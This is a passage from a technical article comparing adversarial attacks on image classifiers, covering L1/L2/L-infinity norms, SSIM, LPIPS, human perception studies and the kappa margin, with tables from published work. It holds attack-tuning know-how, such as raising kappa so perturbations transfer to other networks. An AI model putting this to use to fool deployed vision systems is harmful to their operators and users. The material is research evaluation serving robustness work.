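| L-infinity | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.2** |

All three solutions close the gap exactly. The L1 solution puts the whole change into the value with the steepest slope, while the L2 solution spreads the change in proportion to the slopes. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so the other values can change by the same amount without increasing the norm.

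EAD's L1 penalty leaves pixel values with shallow slopes unchanged, so the remaining values have to change more to close the same gap, which raises L2 and L-infinity. EAD still spreads the change over more than one value, because its objective includes the squared L2 term, the slopes vary as the image changes, and no pixel value can go above 1.

One way to measure this concentration is the effective support used in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*:

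$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

If an attack changes 100 values equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the effective support is 100. Applying the formula to Chen and colleagues' mean norms gives only rough figures, because the ratio of two means generally differs from the mean of the individual ratios. The attacks still differ widely, with about 2,400 values for I-FGM-L-infinity, 1,200 for CW-L2, 270 for EAD with the elastic-net rule and 100 for EAD with the L1 rule. Each pixel has three of these colour values, so 100 values could belong to as few as 34 pixels.

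Chen and colleagues also varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the average-case results under the elastic-net rule, and its last column gives the result of the same rough calculation.

| Beta | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity | Effective support, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.39 | 0.392 | 0.045 | 1,170 |
| 0.00001 | 12.24 | 0.391 | 0.047 | 980 |
| 0.0001 | 10.4 | 0.414 | 0.058 | 630 |
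| 0.001 | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 8.106 | 0.741 | 0.209 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 7.735 | 1.075 | 0.426 | 50 |

A $\beta$ of 0.00001 lowers L1 by 9% and leaves L2 practically unchanged. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers L1 by only 1%, but it raises L2 by 48% and more than doubles L-infinity. A paper that runs EAD at 0.01, the default in Foolbox, and compares attacks by L2 will make EAD look much worse than it does in Chen and colleagues' results.

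An attack can keep L1 low without such large single changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* adds a cap on each value's change to three L1 attacks, though not to EAD. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L1 budget of 4, APGD's success rate was 96.0% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. To check that the capped attack was not just using less of its budget, the uncapped attack was rerun at the same L1 for each image. The cap lowered the median L-infinity from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised the median effective support from 37 to 90.

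The cap has to apply during the search so that the attack can move the change to other values. Clipping the finished images to 16/255 instead reduced APGD's success rate to 46.7%. Results varied more on defended networks. On one trained against L-infinity changes, every cap tested reduced APGD's success rate by more than 5% of its original value.

L1 and L2 are also not the only options. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested norms between them on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, using:

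$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}, \quad 1 \le p \le 2$$

One study notes that papers often choose the distance limit arbitrarily, which makes results under different norms hard to compare. It sets its own limits by the attack's effect, aiming to reduce the network's accuracy to one third of its normal level. $L_p$ norms with $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best balance between changes concentrated in a few values and changes that vary smoothly across the image.

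### Are L2 and L-infinity insufficient?

EAD with the L1 rule succeeded on every image despite its large L2 and L-infinity distances. Chen and colleagues infer from this that those two norms are "insufficient for evaluating the robustness of neural networks".

The success rate alone does not support that conclusion, because any competent iterative attack should reach 100% on an undefended network with no distance limit.

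EAD's mean L-infinity distance of 0.17 is about 43 brightness steps, more than five times the usual limit of 8/255, and its mean L2 distance of 0.613 is above the usual limit of 0.5. Tests within those limits would miss many of EAD's images, so a network could pass the tests and still mislabel those images.

Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment on adversarial training supports the same conclusion. Retraining a network on EAD's images raised the mean L1 of a later EAD attack from 14.11 to 17.04, or 21%. Retraining it on CW's images raised that figure to only 15.49, or 10%. Both kinds of training raised the mean L2 of a later CW attack by nearly the same amount. Training on L2-based examples therefore gave less protection against L1-based ones than training on L1-based examples did, at least on this dataset.

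Defended CIFAR-10 networks provide stronger evidence. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack under several norms on networks trained against different kinds of change. The table shows the robust accuracy of two of these networks.

| Network trained against | L-infinity of 8/255 | L2 of 0.5 | L1 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| L1 changes | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

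An L1 limit of 12 is enough to change twelve values from black to full brightness, and almost enough to change every value by one brightness step. The three limits are not equally difficult, so the first network's fall from 67.8% to 10.3% could be partly because 12 is a generous limit. That can't explain why the order of the networks reverses, with the first 32 points ahead under L-infinity and 42 points behind under L1.

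These results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that L2 and L-infinity tests are not enough. An L1 test would not be enough on its own either, because the network with the better L1 result does much worse under L-infinity.

A norm can be useful even if it covers only some kinds of change. Carlini and colleagues defend distance limits as a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker is allowed to do. The limit makes robustness a well-defined quantity, whether or not the limit matches what people can see. They accept that a network that resists changes within the limit may still fail against realistic attackers, but argue that one that doesn't will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

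In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that this threat model has much to do with security. They found no real-world case where an attacker has to start from a given image and make a change nobody can detect. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also note that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is large in any of these norms.

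Their objection matters most for claims that a defence makes a system secure. It matters less for comparing attacks, because one attack can find smaller L2 changes than another even if no real attacker cares about L2. But a smaller L2 change does not make an attack more dangerous or the change harder to notice.

### Conventions that change the reported distance

Papers also report the same norm in different ways. Here is the mean distance for CW-L2 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, converted to several conventions.

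| Convention | Reported value |
|---|---|
| L2, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.392 |
| L2, pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.392 |
| L2, pixel values from −1 to 1 | 0.784 |
| L2, pixel values from 0 to 255 | 100 |
| Squared L2, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.154 |
| Root-mean-square change, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.0071 |

**Pixel scale.** All three norms grow in proportion to the width of the scale, so scales of 0 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5 give the same distances. Confusing the two can still ruin an experiment, because clipping an image on the second scale to the range from 0 to 1 raises every value darker than mid-grey to mid-grey. Carlini and Wagner state that all their distances use the 0 to 1 scale. Many classifiers also standardise their inputs by dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, and a distance measured after that step is no longer on the 0 to 1 scale. *How Much Do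 ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* avoids this by putting the standardisation inside the classifier.

CW and EAD both minimise the squared L2 distance, but their papers report the unsquared distance. Squaring makes the gap between attacks look larger. EAD with the L1 rule has 1.56 times the L2 distance of CW, but about 2.4 times the squared distance. Taking the square root of a mean squared distance doesn't give the mean distance. For two images with L2 distances of 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, but the square root of the mean squared distance is 0.447.

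Carlini and Wagner call L2 the "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula sums the squares without dividing by the number of values. A reader who calculated a true root mean square would get a distance 55.4 times too small.

Rounding an adversarial image to whole brightness levels can change its distance from the original as well as its label. For example, a largest change of 0.018 is 4.6 brightness steps, which rounds to 5 steps, or 0.0196, and raises L-infinity by 9%. L1 can move either way, because rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. Researchers should therefore measure the distance and check the label on the same version of the image.

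Even when two papers follow the same conventions, their distances may not match. Carlini and Wagner report an average-case L2 of 0.33 for CW on CIFAR-10, while Chen and colleagues report 0.392 for the same attack and network architecture. Chen and colleagues used only correctly classified images, trained their own copy of the network and ran fewer iterations. They report an L2 of 0.502 for EAD with the elastic-net rule, which is 28% above their own CW result but 52% above Carlini and Wagner's.

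## Structural similarity and what people notice

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms ignore what surrounds a changed pixel, so grain in a clear sky counts as much as the same grain in grass, even though people notice it more easily in the sky. The structural similarity index (SSIM) accounts for some of this difference by comparing patterns within small areas of the original and altered images.

### The SSIM formula

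SSIM multiplies three terms. For an area of the original image, marked $o$, and the same area of the altered one, marked $a$, Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use this version:

$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2 m_o m_a + C_1}{m_o^2 + m_a^2 + C_1}}_{\text{luminance}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{2 s_o s_a + C_2}{s_o^2 + s_a^2 + C_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{s_{oa} + C_3}{s_o s_a + C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

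Here $m$ is the mean pixel value, $s$ the standard deviation and $s_{oa}$ the covariance of the two areas.

- Luminance compares the average brightness.
- Contrast compares how widely the values spread around that average.
- Structure is close to a correlation. It is 1 if the same pixels are light and dark in both areas, near 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and negative if light and dark have swapped places.

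The constants keep the fractions stable in black or flat areas, where the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. $C_1$ is the square of 0.01 times the range of pixel values, $C_2$ is the square of 0.03 times that range, and $C_3$ is half of $C_2$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, $C_1$ is 0.0001 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. With this choice of $C_3$, the contrast and structure terms combine into a single fraction, $(2 s_{oa} + C_2)/(s_o^2 + s_a^2 + C_2)$.

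### Equal norms, different scores

A made-up patch of four pixels has the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. One attack raises every value by 0.05. Another raises the first two and lowers the last two by the same amount. Both changes have an L1 norm of 0.2, an L2 norm of 0.1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.05.

| Change | New values | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.45, 0.65, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
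| Noise | 0.45, 0.65, 0.35, 0.55 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.899 | 0.893 |

The brightness shift leaves the pattern intact, so it barely lowers the structural similarity score. The noise keeps the average brightness but disturbs the pattern, so the structure term falls.

The score also depends on what the patch looked like before the noise was added. The next table shows scores for three patches with the same average brightness and the same added noise.

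| Original patch | SSIM after the noise |
|---|---|
| Flat: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.265 |
| Moderate texture: 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.893 |
| Strong texture: 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.986 |

The same brightness shift lowers structural similarity more in dark areas. Raising the average brightness from 0.5 to 0.55 gives a luminance term of 0.995, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 gives 0.80.

Hameed and György show a similar case with a real attack on a handwritten 3 from MNIST. EAD's image had an L1 of 10.95, an L2 of 2.69 and an L-infinity of 1.0, and the digit was almost unrecognisable. Their own attack produced nearly the same norms (10.88, 2.67 and 0.99), but the digit was still easy to read. The SSIM was 0.39 for EAD's image and 0.58 for theirs. They chose this digit because EAD had damaged it badly, so the example doesn't show what usually happens.

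### Reading SSIM on 32×32 images

Most attacks on CIFAR-10 make changes so small that their SSIM scores crowd near 1. For noise unrelated to the pattern, with a mean squared change of $n$, in a patch with variance $s_o^2$, the shortfall from 1 is:

$$1 - \text{SSIM} = \frac{n}{2 s_o^2 + n + C_2}$$

In the comparison with EAD, CW-L2 has a mean L2 of 0.392, which gives an $n$ of about 0.00005 if the change is spread evenly over the image. In a patch of moderate texture, with a variance of 0.01, the SSIM is then 0.998. Doubling the L2 to 0.784 lowers the SSIM only to 0.991. The shortfall from 1 quadruples, from 0.0024 to 0.0095, but a table with two decimals would show 1.00 and 0.99. The SSIM scores that Alkhouri and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for CW, EAD and BOSS all lie between 0.978 and 0.9999.

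Differences this small are easy to confuse with differences between implementations. Three settings matter most.

SSIM software usually slides a small window across the image, computes a score at each position and averages the scores. Hameed and György instead write the formula with means and variances for the whole image. Suppose half of an image is flat, the other half has the strong texture from the table, and an attack adds the noise only to the flat half. Small windows score about 0.26 in the flat half and 1 in the textured half, averaging 0.63. Whole-image statistics give 0.99, because the texture's variance is much larger than the noise's.

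The common 11×11 window covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.24% of a 224×224 one, so the comparison is much less local on CIFAR-10. If the window has to stay inside the image, pixels near the edge fall into fewer windows. Only 14% of CIFAR-10 pixels fall into the full 121 windows, compared with 83% of pixels in a 224×224 image.

**Colour.** Hameed and György compute SSIM for red, green and blue separately and average the three scores. They report relatively high scores on CIFAR-10 even for larger changes and attribute this to the averaging. If an attack lowers the score of one channel to 0.7 and leaves the others at 1, the average is 0.9. Converting the images to greyscale first can hide a change completely. With the usual conversion weights, raising red by 0.05 and lowering green by about 0.025 leaves the grey value unchanged, so the SSIM is exactly 1.

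The score also depends on the pixel range the software assumes. If it assumes values from 0 to 255 but the image uses 0 to 1, $C_2$ becomes 58.5, much larger than the other terms in the fraction, and the noisy patch scores 0.99996 instead of the correct 0.893.

A paper that reports SSIM on CIFAR-10 should state the window, the treatment of colour and the pixel range, or name the software and version. Otherwise, a gap of 0.01 between two papers may be due entirely to how SSIM was computed.

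### Attacks that optimise SSIM

BOSS uses SSIM only to decide when to stop, whereas Hameed and György build it into the search. Their attack keeps CW's logit loss but replaces the distance penalty with minimum values for SSIM. Optimising the full SSIM formula is difficult, so they set one minimum for luminance and another for contrast and structure combined, each 0.99 on CIFAR-10. While the image is below a minimum, the attack keeps raising the penalty for that shortfall. One version starts from the original image and the other from an adversarial image already produced by EAD.

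They compared both versions with EAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and three defended networks. With no minimum SSIM, the SSIM attacks succeeded on every image, while EAD fell short of 100% on two of the networks. The largest difference in image quality was on a network trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training. There, 4.5% of EAD's successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack that started from the original. When success also required an SSIM of at least 0.8, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than EAD's, and at 0.9 it was up to 20 points higher.

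Some of that lead may come from EAD's settings. Hameed and György ran EAD with a $\beta$ of 0.01. EAD might have scored better on SSIM with the original 0.001, which gives a much smaller L2 distortion.

An attack that optimizes SSIM need not keep L2 small. In the patch of moderate texture, the brightness shift of 0.05 lowers SSIM by 0.0045. Noise that lowers SSIM by the same amount would have a typical change of only 0.0097 per value, so at equal SSIM the brightness shift can be five times as large in L2. Strong texture can also take about three times as much noise as moderate texture for the same drop in SSIM. A table that ranks attacks by L2 will therefore tend to place an SSIM attack below CW, even where the SSIM attack's changes are harder to see.

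The extra computation is modest. The version that starts from the original image searches for the weight $c$ as EAD does, with nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each, and computing SSIM takes little time compared with a pass through a large classifier. The version that starts from EAD's image can run only after EAD finishes, but it reuses the $c$ that EAD found. If it runs for 1,000 iterations, it adds about a ninth to the 9,000 gradients that EAD computes.

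Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the attack unchanged and choose a better image from its run. Hameed and György saved the successful image with the highest SSIM from the 20 steps of a PGD attack, instead of taking the last one. Among images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, this raised the success rate by about 6 to 11% without computing any additional gradients.

SSIM can also help identify successes that should not count. When PGD's limit was raised to 20/255, the accuracy of one defended network fell to about 8%, but some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. Pictures of an airplane and a deer had become pictures of other animals, so the classifier's new label may have been right. Hameed and György judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable, but found that changes could still be visible at 0.95 and above. They based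 both judgements on their own inspection of the images, not on a study with participants.

### LPIPS and its dependence on a network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Despite its name, it is a distance: 0 means that the two images look the same to the network, and higher values mean that they differ more. For each chosen layer $l$, with $H_l \times W_l$ positions, it compares the feature vectors $a$ and $b$ of the two images after scaling them to unit length:

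$$d(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(a^l_{hw} - b^l_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts, and Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgements. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), a paper on making the measure more robust, they also built BAPPS, a large dataset of such judgements, to test how well LPIPS and other measures agree with people.

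Alkhouri and colleagues acknowledge that LPIPS is meant to mimic human perception, but they preferred SSIM for BOSS because LPIPS depends on a classifier and they wanted a universal measure.

The network inside LPIPS does not have to be the one under attack, but the objection still applies. Two papers that use different networks inside LPIPS get different distances for the same pair of images. *R-LPIPS* raises the more specific problem that measures built on deep features inherit neural networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes. A change that people can't see may therefore produce a large LPIPS distance, and an attacker who optimises LPIPS may find a visible change with a small distance.

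The case for LPIPS over SSIM is that its weights come from human judgements, while SSIM's formula is fixed in advance. LPIPS features also respond to textures and shapes, so a slightly displaced texture can still count as similar. This advantage may be smaller on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. VGG-16, one of the networks LPIPS can use, shrinks them to a 2×2 grid by its last group of convolutional layers, compared with a 14×14 grid for a 224×224 image.

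Optimising LPIPS would also take more time than optimising SSIM, because every iteration would need a forward and a backward pass through the LPIPS network as well as the attacked classifier. With the small CIFAR-10 networks of the early attack papers, the LPIPS network could easily account for most of the run time.

### Human studies of norms and SSIM

Finding out which measure best matches what people see requires asking them, and few studies have done so for CIFAR-10. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw a source image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. The ten source images came from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The participants largely agreed with one another, and their ranking differed from the ranking by L1. The experiment did not include SSIM.

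*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) studied when people first notice a difference between two images. If a measure matched human vision, its value at that point would be about the same for every image and every kind of change. None of the measures tested, which included pixel norms, 1 − SSIM and distances between neural network features, met this standard. The norm with $p = 3$, which attack papers rarely use, came closest, but its value still varied considerably.

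Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues ran a more detailed study on ImageNet in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). They altered 12 photographs with six attacks, including CW, at five strengths each. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with the average ratings. The linear correlation is calculated after fitting a curve to the scores, and the rank correlation uses only their order.

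| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Number of changed pixels (L0) | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change. Their results support this for L-infinity but not for L2, which ranked the images slightly more like people did than SSIM did. PSNR is a logarithm of the mean squared change, so it ranks images of the same size exactly as L2 does, and the two have the same rank correlation. L2's lower linear correlation therefore reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than any information that L2 lacks.

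The correlations are also high partly because the images ranged from invisibly changed to severely damaged, and almost any sensible measure can separate those extremes. When every attack in a CIFAR-10 table makes a small change, the differences are much finer, so a correlation of 0.94 over the full range does not show that SSIM can rank the attacks.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp-norm distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. They also found that SSIM and similar measures handle some changes that people tolerate poorly, such as when an attack rotates an image or moves it sideways.

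### SCOOTER and attacks without a distance limit

The attacks in those studies mostly add noise. Unrestricted attacks instead recolour or redraw parts of the image, and papers often call the changes imperceptible without properly testing whether people notice them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour-based and three diffusion-based attacks with 346 participants.

Each participant passed a colour-vision test and a comprehension check, then rated 50 real images, 50 images modified by one attack and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants saw one image at a time, without the original next to it. The images came from ImageNet, and the attacked network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

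Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
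| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks exceeded the permitted margin. AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the margin, and the attack fooled the network on only 8.1% of the images. NCF had by far the highest success rate but was also the easiest to spot. The network's adversarial training may have made these gaps wider than they would be on an undefended model.

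Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 automatic measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with the ratings of individual images. The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for the learned measure TOPIQ on SemAdv's images. SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15 on those images, at 0.07. For the other five attacks, no measure had a correlation above 0.27.

This does not contradict the 0.94 that Fezza and colleagues found for SSIM, because participants in the two studies had different tasks. Fezza's participants compared an image with its original, as SSIM does, while SCOOTER's participants judged whether a single image looked real. If a red car in a photograph is recolored blue, the image can look entirely real and still differ greatly from the original.

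Sparse ratings also explain some of the low correlations. DiffAttack's 1,125 rated images received about two ratings each, so their averages are very noisy. Sparse ratings can't be the only cause, because AdvPP's images received about ten ratings each and the best correlation for that attack was still only 0.10.

### Image-quality scores for diffusion-based attacks

The distinction between likeness and realism also matters when scoring diffusion-based attacks, which pass an image through a generative model instead of adding a change to its pixels. Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack steers a diffusion model using the probabilities a classifier returns, and they compared its image quality with that of earlier methods. The table includes NIQE, which measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs and does not need the original. Lower is better for both LPIPS and NIQE.

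| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 1 | 0 | 5.64 |
| ACA | 0.565 | 0.386 | 7.52 |
| APA, version SG | 0.650 | 0.250 | 6.16 |
| DiffAttack | 0.664 | 0.143 | 5.83 |
| APA, version GC | 0.667 | 0.220 | 5.50 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | 0.685 | 0.107 | 5.20 |
| Latent-SimBA, 360 queries | 0.721 | 0.077 | 5.69 |

The two "Latent" attacks are versions of Chen and colleagues' own method. The scores were measured on ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, so they are not comparable with the 0.98 or higher that attacks reach on CIFAR-10.

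Most of the shortfall in SSIM probably comes from the diffusion model redrawing the image rather than from the attack. Even Latent-SimBA, a weak attack that lowered the classifiers' average accuracy only from 89.4% to 79.6%, produced images with an SSIM of just 0.72. The diffusion model compresses the photograph and then reconstructs it, which slightly shifts fine details such as fur or leaves.

SSIM heavily penalises detail that has moved, because it compares pixels at the same position. If a patch of striped texture has the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, moving the stripes by one pixel changes them to 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The texture looks the same to a person, but the SSIM is −0.91. CW and EAD avoid this penalty because they start from the original pixels and leave most of the detail in place.

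A redrawn image therefore doesn't necessarily look fake because its SSIM is low, or real because its NIQE is natural. DiffAttack's NIQE is close to that of the unaltered photographs, yet SCOOTER's participants gave its images a mean rating of −1.39. They found ACA's images more convincing, although ACA does worse than DiffAttack on all three measures in the table. The two studies attacked different networks, which may explain part of the mismatch. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so one would expect a low SSIM however real they look.

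## Adversarial confidence and the margin kappa

The norms and SSIM compare two images. Comparison tables often also report how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label. Two different quantities describe this, and papers often call both "confidence". Kappa is a logit gap that the user of CW or EAD chooses before the attack. Adversarial confidence is a probability that the researcher measures on the finished image.

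### What kappa does during an attack

The loss in CW and EAD stops falling at $-\kappa$, which it reaches once the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by $\kappa$. In the made-up cat example, where the logit for "cat" is 2.0, a $\kappa$ of 5 keeps the loss falling until the logit for "dog" reaches 7.0. Past that point, the distance term moves the image back toward the original, so the attack settles where "dog" leads by about 5.

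An implementation must also apply kappa when checking whether an image counts as a success. CW and EAD keep the successful image with the smallest distortion. If reaching the target label were enough for success, that image would usually be just past the decision boundary, whatever the value of kappa. The published code for CW-L2 avoids this by subtracting kappa from the target's logit before checking the label.

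### From a logit gap to a probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{Z_t}$ gives the target's probability in terms of its lead over each other class:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(Z_t - Z_i)}}$$

Suppose the target leads its nearest rival by exactly kappa. The rival then adds $e^{-\kappa}$ to the sum. On CIFAR-10 there are eight other classes, which trail by at least as much, so each adds between 0 and $e^{-\kappa}$. The whole sum lies between $e^{-\kappa}$ and $9e^{-\kappa}$, which gives:

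$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-\kappa}} \;\le\; p_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Kappa | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

The probability is near the upper limit when the classifier assigns almost all the probability to two labels, and at the lower limit when the other nine classes are tied.

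A minimum-norm attack with kappa at 0 therefore produces low confidence by design. At the boundary, the wrong label has a probability of at most 50%, and real attacks stop slightly past the boundary, so they end up slightly higher. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls attacks of this kind "zero-confidence", although the margin is zero, not the probability. If a table compares CW at a kappa of 0 with an attack that aims for a high probability, the gap in confidence mostly reflects the settings and does not show that CW cannot reach 99%.

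Confidence is also uninformative above a kappa of 10, because it rounds to 100.0% for every attack in a table with one decimal, even though images with a kappa of 10 and 40 can behave very differently on another network.

The limits also depend on the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the 9 in the formula becomes 999, and a kappa of 5 guarantees a probability of only 13%.

### Why kappa does not carry over between networks

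Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every image's predicted label unchanged, so the decision boundaries and the smallest adversarial changes stay the same. But it turns a logit gap of 0.05 into a gap of 5, which raises the same image's target probability from at most 51% to at least 94%. A kappa of 5, which is demanding on the original network, is therefore almost no requirement on the scaled one.

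Defensive distillation has nearly this effect. The developer trains the network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then removes the division after training. With a temperature of 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large, because training still pushes the divided logits towards their usual size. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits had a mean of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. By that ratio, a kappa of 5 on the ordinary network corresponds to about 415 on the distilled one. The standard deviations, 6.4 and 457, were about as large as the means, so the scale also varies a good deal between images on the same network.

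Adversarial confidence has the same weakness because it is calculated from the same logits. It may be higher on one network than on another only because the first network produces larger logits.

One alternative is a measure that ignores the scale of the logits. *DNNShield* (2022), a paper on a defence against high-confidence attacks, uses the number of standard deviations by which the highest logit exceeds the mean logit. In its example, an adversarial image with little distortion scores 4.18 and a high-confidence version of the same image scores 12. This measure works poorly for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, because the highest of ten numbers can be at most three standard deviations above their mean. Two classes that tie far ahead of eight equal ones score 2, so the range from a tie to a clear win would have to fit between 2 and 3.

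### What a larger kappa costs on CIFAR-10

In *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) ran several attacks with kappa between 0 and 30. They used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, random target labels and a network with Carlini and Wagner's architecture. Their own attack uses the CW loss, but it changes each pixel value by a multiple of that value's gradient and uses Adam to adjust the multiples.

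The table compares it with the longest of their three CW settings. Both attacks succeeded on every image at each kappa shown.

| Kappa | Zhang and colleagues' attack, mean L2 | Iterations | CW, mean L2 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 28 | 1.876 | 197 |
| 5 | 1.008 | 28 | 1.977 | 200 |
| 10 | 1.146 | 30 | 2.032 | 207 |
| 15 | 1.280 | 34 | 2.058 | 213 |
| 20 | 1.415 | 38 | 2.089 | 219 |
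| 25 | 1.547 | 42 | 2.096 | 223 |

At a kappa of 30, the two attacks took 47 and 228 iterations.

Raising kappa from 0 to 25 increased the mean L2 by 81% for Zhang and colleagues' attack but by only 12% for CW. CW still made larger changes at every setting, so the smaller increase does not make it the better choice for high-confidence images. Its mean L2 at a kappa of 0 is more than five times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner reported for random targets. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 100 iterations for each value of $c$ and tuned CW to succeed quickly, so it probably went well past the decision boundary on many images. Those images would have needed little extra distortion to meet a higher kappa.

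The other attack stayed closer to the boundary, so its figures better show how much distortion a margin adds. Its mean L2 rose by 0.13 to 0.15 for each increase of 5 in kappa. This steady rise fits Carlini and Wagner's observation that the target's logit increases almost linearly on the way to the adversarial example. If the same rise applied to a well-run CW attack with a mean L2 of 0.392 at a kappa of 0, its mean would be about 0.54 at a kappa of 5 and 1.08 at 25. These rough estimates suggest that even a moderate kappa takes the mean distortion past the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

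Kappa's effect on the number of iterations is less clear. CW with a shorter search needed slightly fewer iterations as kappa rose, from 109 at kappa = 0 to 98 at kappa = 30. Both attacks end a run early when it stops improving, so the count also depends on how soon that happens.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the network gives the target label. The 100% success rates therefore don't confirm that every image reached the full margin.

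### What it buys: transfer to a second network

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network that the attacker did not use to make it. Carlini and Wagner suspected that images which the first network misclassifies strongly would transfer more often. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The share of images that transferred rose linearly with kappa and levelled off near 100% at a kappa of about 20. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, reaching that level required a kappa of 40.

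In their EAD paper, Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer test from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one, with random target labels. The table gives the share of images to which the distilled network assigned the target label, and the mean L2 distortion of those images. EAD used the elastic-net rule.

| Kappa | CW, success | CW, mean L2 | EAD, success | EAD, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
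| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

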